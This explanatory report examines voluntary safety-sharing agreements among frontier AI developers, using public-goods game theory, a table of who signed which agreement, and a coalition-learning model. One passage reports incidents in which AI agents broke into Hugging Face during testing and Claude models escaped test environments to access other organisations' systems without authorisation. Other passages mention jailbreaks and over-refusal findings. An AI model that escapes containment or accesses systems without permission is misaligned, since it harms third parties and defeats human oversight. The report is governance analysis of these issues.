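# Overlapping coalitions or one inclusive coalition: voluntary safety agreements among AI developers without enforcement

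## Why is safety sharing among AI developers a public-goods problem?

Voluntary safety agreements are promises that AI companies make to one another, or jointly to a government, about reducing the dangers of their models. The most important companies are frontier developers, which build models at or near the most capable level. They can promise safety sharing, which means giving other developers safety-relevant information or work, such as warnings of attacks, test methods, incident reports or research results. If no court or regulator enforces such a promise, it lasts as long as each company finds it worth keeping.

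In a simple example, six developers can each pay to produce safety work and share it with the others, but nobody can compel them to. They may organise as one group of six or as several smaller, overlapping groups. Which arrangement gets more safety work shared?

Six is a realistic number of developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint safety commitment, labelled "morally binding", at the White House in September 2026, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The example is imperfect because Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker. Earlier that month, OpenAI said it was working on safety with just two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

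A coalition is a group of developers that have joined in an agreement. For six developers, A to F, an inclusive coalition is a single agreement that covers all of them. Overlapping coalitions are several agreements whose memberships intersect, such as ABC, CDE and EFA, where A, C and E each belong to two. Parallel coalitions have no members in common, such as ABC and DEF. The inclusive coalition has the advantage of leaving nobody out, but whether it is the right choice depends on why developers might fail to share. There are two quite different possible reasons.

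### Public goods and club goods

A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this standard classification to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, so it is a public good that benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. A satellite network is also not rivalrous, but its owners can shut people out, so it is a club good, available only to members.

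Safety work can be a club good or a public good. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member firms agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its *FMF Information Sharing* includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, among its examples. A warning about a new jailbreak is a club good if it goes only to member firms, and a public good if the firm that found the jailbreak publishes it. In both cases, if the recipients act on the warning, the drop in successful attacks benefits users and bystanders.

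Blomquist and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep safety knowledge private for long. Intellectual property rights may slow the spread of an advance in, say, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but the knowledge eventually influences practice across the field. They are more cautious about safety methods that also make models more capable, because countries may want to keep those to themselves even where sharing would make AI safer for everyone. A company could well reason the same way.

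Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. A company that pays for a safety measure gets only part of the benefit, so it has reason to do too little and hope that others do more. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in 1965. As Ostrom (2009) retells it in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, the costs of contributing are concentrated and the benefits are diffuse, and once enough people leave the work to others, those others may stop too.

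### A game with six developers

Suppose each of six developers decides whether to produce and share one unit of safety work. A unit costs its producer 1 and gives each developer, including the producer, a benefit of 0.5, for a total of 3. The producer would lose 0.5 and is therefore tempted not to contribute, even though the other five would gain 2.5 between them and the group as a whole would gain 2.

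If all six contribute, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. If one holds back, it still receives 0.5 from each of the other five units, or 2.5 in total, and gives up nothing. Holding back leaves it 0.5 better off, however many of the others contribute. This makes holding back a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. If all six hold back, each ends with 0 instead of 2.

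The quantity that decides the matter is the private marginal return, which is what a contributor itself gets back from one more unit of its own contribution. Here it is 0.5. In general, with *N* developers, a total benefit *b* per unit and contributions *g*, developer *i* ends up with

$$\pi_i = \frac{b}{N}(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N) - g_i$$

and the private marginal return is *b/N*. The group gains from a contribution whenever *b* is above 1. The contributor gains only when *b/N* is above 1, which for six developers means a *b* above 6. Anywhere between 1 and 6, what is good for the group is bad for whoever does it.

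Experimental economists call this quantity the marginal per capita return. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines it as what a player gets from moving one token into the common account, divided by what that token would have earned in the player's private account. So for a developer, the cost of a unit of safety work includes what the developer would have earned if the same engineers had worked on products.

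Isaac and colleagues also separate the private marginal return from group size, which matters for any argument about coalitions. Some goods give each user less as more people share them, but a jailbreak warning does not. A seventh developer could use it without reducing the benefit to the first six. The total benefit would rise from 3 to 3.5, and the private marginal return would stay at 0.5. For a good of this kind, a larger group does not by itself make free-riding more profitable.

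People are less selfish than the dominant strategy implies. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes an experiment with this same return. Four students get $5 each and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it evenly, so each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver. Theory predicts that the students will contribute nothing, but they typically contribute between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group. Companies with shareholders may not behave the same way.

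If the total benefit of a unit rises from 3 to 9 and nothing else changes, the private marginal return becomes 1.5, so a contributor gets back more than it puts in.

| Net result for a developer | Unit worth 3 in total | Unit worth 9 in total |
|---|---|---|
| All six contribute | 2 | 8 |
| Five contribute: each contributor | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Five contribute: the one that holds back | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| One contributes: the contributor | −0.5 | 0.5 |
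| Nobody contributes | 0 | 0 |

A developer that knows these payoffs contributes even if no other developer does. Olson called a group with such members "privileged", meaning that at least one member has enough reason to provide the good whatever the others do.

But when a unit is worth 9 and five of the six developers contribute, the one that holds back ends with 7.5 and the contributors with 6.5. The free-rider would have had 8 by contributing, but this cannot be seen from the observed results, which show it ahead of every other developer by 1. That gap is the cost it saved, and it is the same when a unit is worth 3, because all six draw the same benefit from the common stock. A developer that learns by comparing its own results with its rivals' will therefore conclude in both cases that free-riding is the better choice, although this is wrong when a unit is worth 9.

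So developers may fail to share because their interests conflict with the group's, or because they cannot see where their own interest lies. Only a change in payoffs can remove a conflict of interest, but better information might help developers recognize their own interest. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) bases its case for overlapping coalitions on this second problem.

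Nobody has measured *b* for real safety work, and it surely differs between a jailbreak warning and a year of research. The game also includes only the six developers' gains. The public benefits too, without contributing, so a level of sharing that is best for all six developers may still be too low for everyone else.

### What "without enforcement" rules out

An agreement is without enforcement if nobody can penalise a member for failing to contribute. This rules out fines, expulsion from the coalition, and retaliation by other members who withhold their own work.

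Ruling out retaliation is a strong assumption. Ostrom lists four assumptions behind the usual prediction that nobody will cooperate: everyone knows all the payoffs, everyone decides independently and at the same time, nobody communicates, and no central authority enforces agreements. Under these assumptions, the prediction is unambiguous for a game played once or a fixed number of times. But frontier developers deal with each other repeatedly, with no known last round, and in such games the threat of retaliation can keep contributions going. Assuming it away makes the test deliberately hard. If an arrangement sustains sharing without retaliation, it should do at least as well among companies that can retaliate.

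Without enforcement, developers still have two motives to contribute. The first is private benefit, which includes the part of a contribution that comes back to the contributor and any club good that members receive. The line between exclusion from a club good and punishment is thin. A company that gets no warnings because it never joined has not been penalized, but a member expelled for contributing nothing has. The second motive is reputation, since staff, customers and rivals can all think worse of a company that breaks its word. A "morally binding" commitment has only this force. A damaged reputation is also a penalty, but nobody has to agree on it or administer it, so it is available even to companies that have set up no system for punishment.

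Two of the four assumptions fit developers badly, because developers do not know the payoffs and do talk to one another, though with some caution. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with competitors will bring scrutiny under antitrust law, which prohibits collusion. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage information sharing. In the game, this legal doubt raises the cost of a unit above 1 and lowers the private marginal return.

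### Sharing and pacing

Besides sharing, developers might agree on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was about pacing. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed it at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing, as he uses the word, means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. It does not mean halting training. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and accepted that the costs would be significant.

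Sharing and pacing both disadvantage the company that does them and benefit others, but they differ in ways that matter to the model. A developer that shares a jailbreak warning loses some staff time and perhaps a small competitive advantage, while one that slows down alone loses ground to every rival that does not. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026, states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

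The benefits of sharing and pacing also grow differently as more developers take part. A single warning is useful on its own, but one developer's slowdown does little if the other five press on, and becomes valuable only as most of them join. The linear game, in which each unit contributed adds the same benefit, therefore describes sharing tolerably well but pacing poorly. Unsurprisingly, offers to slow down come with conditions. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a promise means little unless the companies can check on each other, so Amodei lists evaluators with employee-like access as the first step, which he says Anthropic would take whether or not its rivals followed.

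The law may also treat sharing safety research and pacing development differently. The same article argues that a coordinated pause raises the most serious antitrust problem. Competitors who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. For joint safety research, the remedy could be modest. An earlier piece in Lawfare suggests that US regulators could signal that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith research instead of condemning it outright. Pacing would probably need more than that, and some in the industry oppose going further. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A finding that some arrangement of coalitions sustains sharing is therefore weak evidence that it would sustain pacing.

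### Where the polycentric idea comes from

Polycentric governance is governance by several independent centres of decision, none of which commands the rest. The idea that several centres might do better than one came out of a dispute about American cities. In the 1950s critics thought metropolitan areas with dozens of separate governments were chaotic. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 that such a system might work perfectly well, and called it "polycentric", meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

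In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls that she and her colleagues, in their studies of policing, never found a large department that provided better direct services to citizens than the smaller departments around it. Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, is best known for her work on commons, natural resources that many people use and nobody fully controls. She and her co-authors reviewed case studies, field comparisons and laboratory experiments and found plenty of free-riding, but also a surprisingly large number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperated. The conventional theory had been that the users of a commons would ruin it unless an outside authority restrained them.

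In her climate papers of 2009 and 2010, Ostrom applied the argument to a global public good. She argued that waiting for a worldwide treaty was the riskiest course, and that cities, states and firms could start without one. The six-developer game illustrates part of the reason. A family that insulates its house lowers its own heating bill whatever the neighbours do, so its private marginal return is higher than counting only the global benefits would suggest. She did not think this eliminated free-riding, and wrote that polycentric systems "are not a panacea".

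This is good evidence that groups can cooperate without a central authority, but weaker evidence that overlapping coalitions would work for six AI developers. The groups that succeeded generally understood their problem, knew who else was involved, and could monitor one another. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Ostrom gave trust the central role. Her polycentric systems also contain units of different sizes, and the larger ones help deal with members who contribute nothing. Six rival companies with a few overlapping agreements have no such larger unit, and they know far less about what their contributions achieve than villagers who share an irrigation canal know about theirs.

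## Which voluntary arrangements do AI developers have, and have they kept to them?

By December 2026, the leading AI developers had been signing safety agreements for more than three years. Five matter most here: the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement, the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the joint commitment six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

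| Developer | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House 2026 | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
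| Nvidia | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| xAI | – | – | yes | in part | yes | – |
| Cohere | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |

The full lists of signatories are longer, as sixteen companies eventually made the 2023 White House commitments and twenty made the Seoul ones. The column for the EU code shows which companies had signed by the time its obligations began in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

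Most Chinese developers have not signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu AI signed at Seoul and a couple of others signed later, but DeepSeek did not. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, formed a largely parallel coalition by signing their own safety commitments, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found to be much like the Seoul ones.

### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

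In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the Biden administration eight promises, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The promises included testing models before release, letting outsiders report flaws, and guarding the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

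The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Still, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, cites developers' adoption of the commitments as evidence that many building blocks of a safety framework already exist in the US.

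The Seoul commitments contain stronger promises. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what safeguards it would apply. The most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

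However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The governments that hosted the summit created no inspector or penalty.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after the 2023 White House event, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement is the only one of the five whose main purpose is sharing safety information between companies.

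The other agreements mostly concern how a company treats its own models. They still contribute to a public good, but they give rival developers nothing to use in their own safety work.

Forum members decide for themselves what to send. The exchanges are confidential, which is sensible for a warning about an unfixed vulnerability, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether some members receive warnings and send none. The Forum has announced no penalty for members that do this.

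### A voluntary code beside a law

The European Commission published the EU code in July 2025 to show companies how they could comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The code's chapter on safety and security adds requirements for developers of the most capable models. They must write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They must also report on each model before its release, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and notify the office of serious incidents within days.

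A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does. Signing therefore gives members a private benefit, a clearer and probably cheaper way to comply. In the six-developer game, this corresponds to a lower cost of contributing for those who join.

The code is voluntary, but it has an enforcement mechanism. The AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

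### How the events of 2026 led to two new arrangements

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

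A series of security incidents made the proposal more urgent. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models and code. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All three companies had promised to test their models carefully, and several of the incidents happened during testing.

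By September researchers were resigning in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei made his proposal for pacing on 12 September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

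The three companies first sought a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for one. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea, and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions a report that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against it. The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government stepped in further, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

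So the small coalition formed because a broader, government-backed arrangement had failed. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. Five days later, all six companies signed a much milder agreement.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The document is about a page long, plus signatures. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day.

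The signatories agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. The companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board should receive the findings and make sure the problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

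Those meetings are the closest the accord comes to sharing safety information. Under the terms Mascellino describes, the auditors report to the board committee of the company they audited. A rival could know that an audit took place without knowing what it found. This matters because the members have only each other's good faith to rely on.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules about who is qualified, but the accord does lack such rules.

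Reactions to the accord depended on what people expected to follow it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. According to the accord itself, laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

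### The planned Standards Authority

The three founders want a more ambitious body. According to 李's summary of the plan, the authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors would fill the gap that Desai found in the accord. The authority would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which suggests that the founders think those commitments are not specific enough.

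Much remained undecided in September. Some members of the working group thought the authority should run tests itself, because they doubted that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the resources. Others had not decided how the authority and the center would divide the work. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, though the group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

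Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The standards could apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to entry, and Cohere's Aidan Gomez had already called the large American developers a "cartel".

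The founders hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not seem to have publicly announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members by early December.

FINRA is a misleading model in one important way, because an AI company that disliked a ruling of the Standards Authority could presumably leave. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry because US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, backs it. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers the Standards Authority would have. Until somebody does, it is best thought of as another voluntary coalition, although one with more specific duties.

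### Agreements between two companies

Developers have also cooperated in pairs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards to allow this. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

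Each company benefited greatly from this safety sharing, because experts with different tests and no reason to be lenient examined its models for free. Neither company was obliged to continue. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though it told Wired that access for safety evaluations would continue. The two companies evidently managed to cooperate on testing during a dispute about something else.

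Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of December 2026, describes a different sort of cooperation. Each company had used its unreleased models to discover weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government before the public, kept the methods to themselves, and each brought its own move to newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. Their restraint about publication was useful because it was joint, since one company's silence would have done very little good if the other had published its method.

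### What would a breach cost?

The 2023 promises, the Seoul commitments, the Forum's agreement and the 2026 accord contain no penalties. Duball confirms that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism for the accord. All four agreements are themselves without enforcement, as the previous section defines it.

The companies that signed these commitments are still subject to ordinary law. After the Hugging Face break-in, plaintiffs in a class action accused OpenAI of violating California's law against unauthorised computer access. They also argued that OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying its agents had acted autonomously. The lawsuit is a penalty for causing harm rather than for breaking a promise, since OpenAI would face it even if it had never signed a safety commitment.

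California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes publishing a framework, which these companies had promised voluntarily at Seoul, a legal duty. A million dollars is a small sum for firms of this size, but a court finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules might hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

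The purest cases of cooperation without enforcement are therefore the Forum's exchange of information, the regular meetings under the 2026 accord, and cooperation between pairs of companies. These are also the arrangements closest to safety sharing. A coalition model that assumes no enforcement fits them quite well, but it fits the companies' promises about their own AI models less well each year.

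### How well have companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of the 2023 promises. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little above half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

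A zero means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point. It might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, so the study probably understates how much companies do. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check is of little use to the other signatories. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet their commitments.

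High scores need the same caution. OpenAI had the best disclosure record in 2025, but in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the break-in. Developers with good disclosure may well behave better on average, but the most prominent case of 2026 is evidence against using disclosure to measure conduct.

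The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether companies published a framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by late 2025, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of the other eight were not frontier developers. All six signatories of the 2026 accord had published one, as had every other developer in the table above except Mistral.

Some companies met the promise loosely. xAI released a draft by the deadline in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months, but it did not publish the final version until August. Google had a framework well before the deadline, but it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which followed some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute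 ended there because there was no one to rule on it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 52%.

This test is much stricter than what the companies agreed to at Seoul. They did not promise to meet the standards of fields such as nuclear engineering, so a score of 35% is not evidence of a broken promise. It is more telling that almost no framework specified a capability level at which the company would pause development, because the Seoul text does commit companies to stop if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds. The frameworks are public, so any company could easily have adopted its rivals' better practices,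 and the gap between 35% and 52% shows how much even the top-scoring company could have gained by doing so.

The exchange of warnings inside the Forum has no comparable score, for the reason given above, and the 2026 accord is barely two months old. The evidence on compliance is therefore weakest for the kind of cooperation that a theory of safety sharing is about.

### Rewriting the promise

Each developer writes its own safety framework, so it can also avoid breaking an inconvenient commitment by revising the framework. All three founders of the Standards Authority have added conditions to their frameworks that depend on what their rivals do.

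In February 2025, Google presented the safeguards in its framework partly as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic kept a unilateral promise the longest. Under its 2023 policy, it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

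Each change is defensible on its own, but together they follow the free-rider's reasoning in the six-developer game. Companies that had promised to contribute unconditionally now promise to contribute if others do, so they need a way to know what the others are doing, which few of the agreements provide.

### Overlapping coalitions, or a core with rings around it?

With so many agreements and so many shared members, it is tempting to say that AI developers already have overlapping coalitions. In the example of the previous section, six developers formed the groups ABC, CDE and EFA. No group contained another, and no developer belonged to all three. Real memberships look quite different if one takes the six signatories of the 2026 accord and asks which of them belong to each arrangement:

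| Arrangement | Members among the six |
|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Frontier Model Forum | the same three and Meta |
| White House 2023 | the same three, Meta and Nvidia |
| Seoul 2024 and White House 2026 | all six |

The groups form a nested core, in which every member of one group also belongs to the next. Two of the arrangements are inclusive coalitions of all six companies. The EU code is the only exception to the nesting, because xAI signed part of it and Meta and Nvidia did not sign it.

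The Forum and the 2026 accord come closer to being overlapping coalitions. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but are not in the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both groups, so any of these four could carry a good practice from one to the other. But three of the four are the core companies again, and a loss of trust among them would damage every arrangement at once.

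The wider rings are generally weaker. All six companies could agree to arrange audits of themselves, but only three were ready to plan common rules for testing and for reporting incidents. This is probably because an agreement that includes everyone can require only what its least willing member will accept, and Meta and Nvidia had opposed a stronger body. The EU code is an exception here too. It can combine wide membership with demanding terms because the law applies even to companies that don't sign.

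Counting memberships also exaggerates how much the coalitions add. A company that uses one safety framework to satisfy the Seoul commitments, the EU code and California's law appears in the table several times for a single contribution. In the example of ABC, CDE and EFA, developer A has two groups of partners and can contribute to each, but a developer that submits the same document under a second agreement is only showing existing work to another group.

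## Why might overlapping coalitions succeed where a single one fails?

Real AI agreements form a nested core, and whether that matters depends on why overlap helps. The fullest explanation comes from a 2020 model that Vasconcelos and colleagues developed with climate agreements in mind. In their model, overlap gives players information they would lack in a single coalition. Members of a single coalition all share the same benefit, so a member that compares itself with the others can see what contributors give up but not what their contributions return. When there are several coalitions, some players belong to one that a contributor has helped and others do not, and the difference between their results shows what the contribution was worth.

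### Players and payoffs

The model has *Z* players, each of which follows one of three strategies. Cooperators join coalitions and contribute to them, defectors join without contributing, and outsiders stay away. All coalitions have the same number of members, *N*. (In the first section's game, *N* stood for all the developers, because they formed a single group.)

A coalition produces a benefit *B* that depends on its members' total contributions. A share *e* of this benefit is a club good. The remaining 1 − *e* is a public good, which reaches outsiders too. Each cooperator contributes *c*, and every member, cooperator or defector, also pays a running cost *c<sub>c</sub>*. If the other members of a coalition contribute *X* in total, the payoffs are

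$$\Pi_C = B(X+c)\left(\frac{e}{N^{\theta'}}+\frac{1-e}{Z^{\theta}}\right)-c-c_c$$

$$\Pi_D = B(X)\left(\frac{e}{N^{\theta'}}+\frac{1-e}{Z^{\theta}}\right)-c_c$$

$$\Pi_O = B(X)\,\frac{1-e}{Z^{\theta}}$$

for a cooperator, a defector and an outsider. For the outsider, *X* is everything the coalition's members contribute.

The exponents θ′ and θ lie between 0 and 1 and measure congestion, or how much one player's use of a good reduces what is left for others. At 0, everyone gets the full benefit, as with a jailbreak warning. At 1, the players divide the benefit equally, as the students in Ledyard's experiment did with the pot.

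The expression in large brackets is the fraction of a coalition's benefit that each member gets. Multiplying it by the extra benefit from one more unit of contribution gives the private marginal return, *r*. An informed player prefers cooperating to defecting whenever *r* is above 1. An outsider will join as a cooperator only if the club good already on offer plus the return on its own contribution exceeds the two costs. If the benefit levels off once most members contribute, *r* then falls below 1, so even well-informed coalitions usually end up with some free-riders.

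Like the game in the first section, the model has no punishment or retaliation. Its players don't remember earlier rounds, and all are the same size, so none is dominant.

### How imitating players learn

Imitating players do not know the payoff equations. At each step, one player compares its average payoff across all its coalitions, *f*<sub>own</sub>, with the average payoff of another player picked at random, *f*<sub>other</sub>. It then adopts the other player's strategy with probability

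$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[\beta\,(f_{\text{own}}-f_{\text{other}})\right]}$$

where β sets how strongly payoffs guide the decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their simulations. A player that sees a rival ahead by 1 then copies it with a probability of 52.5%, and a player that is itself ahead by 1 still switches with a probability of 47.5%. Any single decision is close to a coin toss, but a small bias that always points the same way wins over many steps.

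In the first-person account *Information revealed through overlap in coalition-structured governance*, one of the four researchers grants that players with no information are "a very extreme case", but thinks this is sometimes closer to reality than perfect information. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they know what their safety teams cost and have some idea of what the work achieves.

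### Why the single coalition collapses

Suppose that all members belong to one coalition and that *i* of them contribute. Total contributions are *ic*. Every member, whether it contributed or not, receives the same fraction of the same benefit, *B*(*ic*), and pays the same running cost. The only thing left to tell a cooperator's average payoff from a defector's is the contribution itself:

$$f_C - f_D = -c$$

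The benefit cancels out, so it doesn't matter how large it is, how it grows with contributions or how much of it is a club good. Defectors always do better than cooperators by exactly *c*, so imitators switch from cooperating to defecting more often than the reverse, and contributions fall to zero. The remaining members then bear a running cost for a coalition to which no one contributes, do worse than outsiders and leave as well.

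The first section's table showed this pattern for a linear benefit, and the proof extends it to every benefit function. The pattern depends on the developers' ignorance, because six informed developers with a private marginal return of 1.5 would all contribute in the same single coalition.

Vasconcelos and colleagues express the difference between informed and imitating players as an information penalty, *K*. Informed players become more cooperative when *r* − 1 is positive, while imitating players do so only when *r* − 1 − *K* is positive. In a single coalition *K* equals *r*, so the whole return is hidden from imitating players.

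### What an imitator can see in smaller groups

The 2020 paper gives no simple formula for *K*, but one follows from its equations if each unit contributed adds the same benefit. The formula comes from comparing one cooperator with one defector among *M* members in coalitions of *N*, with every possible combination of members equally common.

The defector is a partner in a fraction (*N* − 1)/(*M* − 1) of the cooperator's coalitions. In those, the two receive the same benefit and differ only by the cost. In the remaining fraction, (*M* − *N*)/(*M* − 1), they sit in different coalitions. The other members of those coalitions contribute the same amount on average, but one coalition has the cooperator's unit and the other does not, so the benefits differ by *r* for each unit of cost. Averaging over both situations gives

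$$\frac{f_C-f_D}{c} = r\,\frac{M-N}{M-1}-1, \qquad K = r\,\frac{N-1}{M-1}$$

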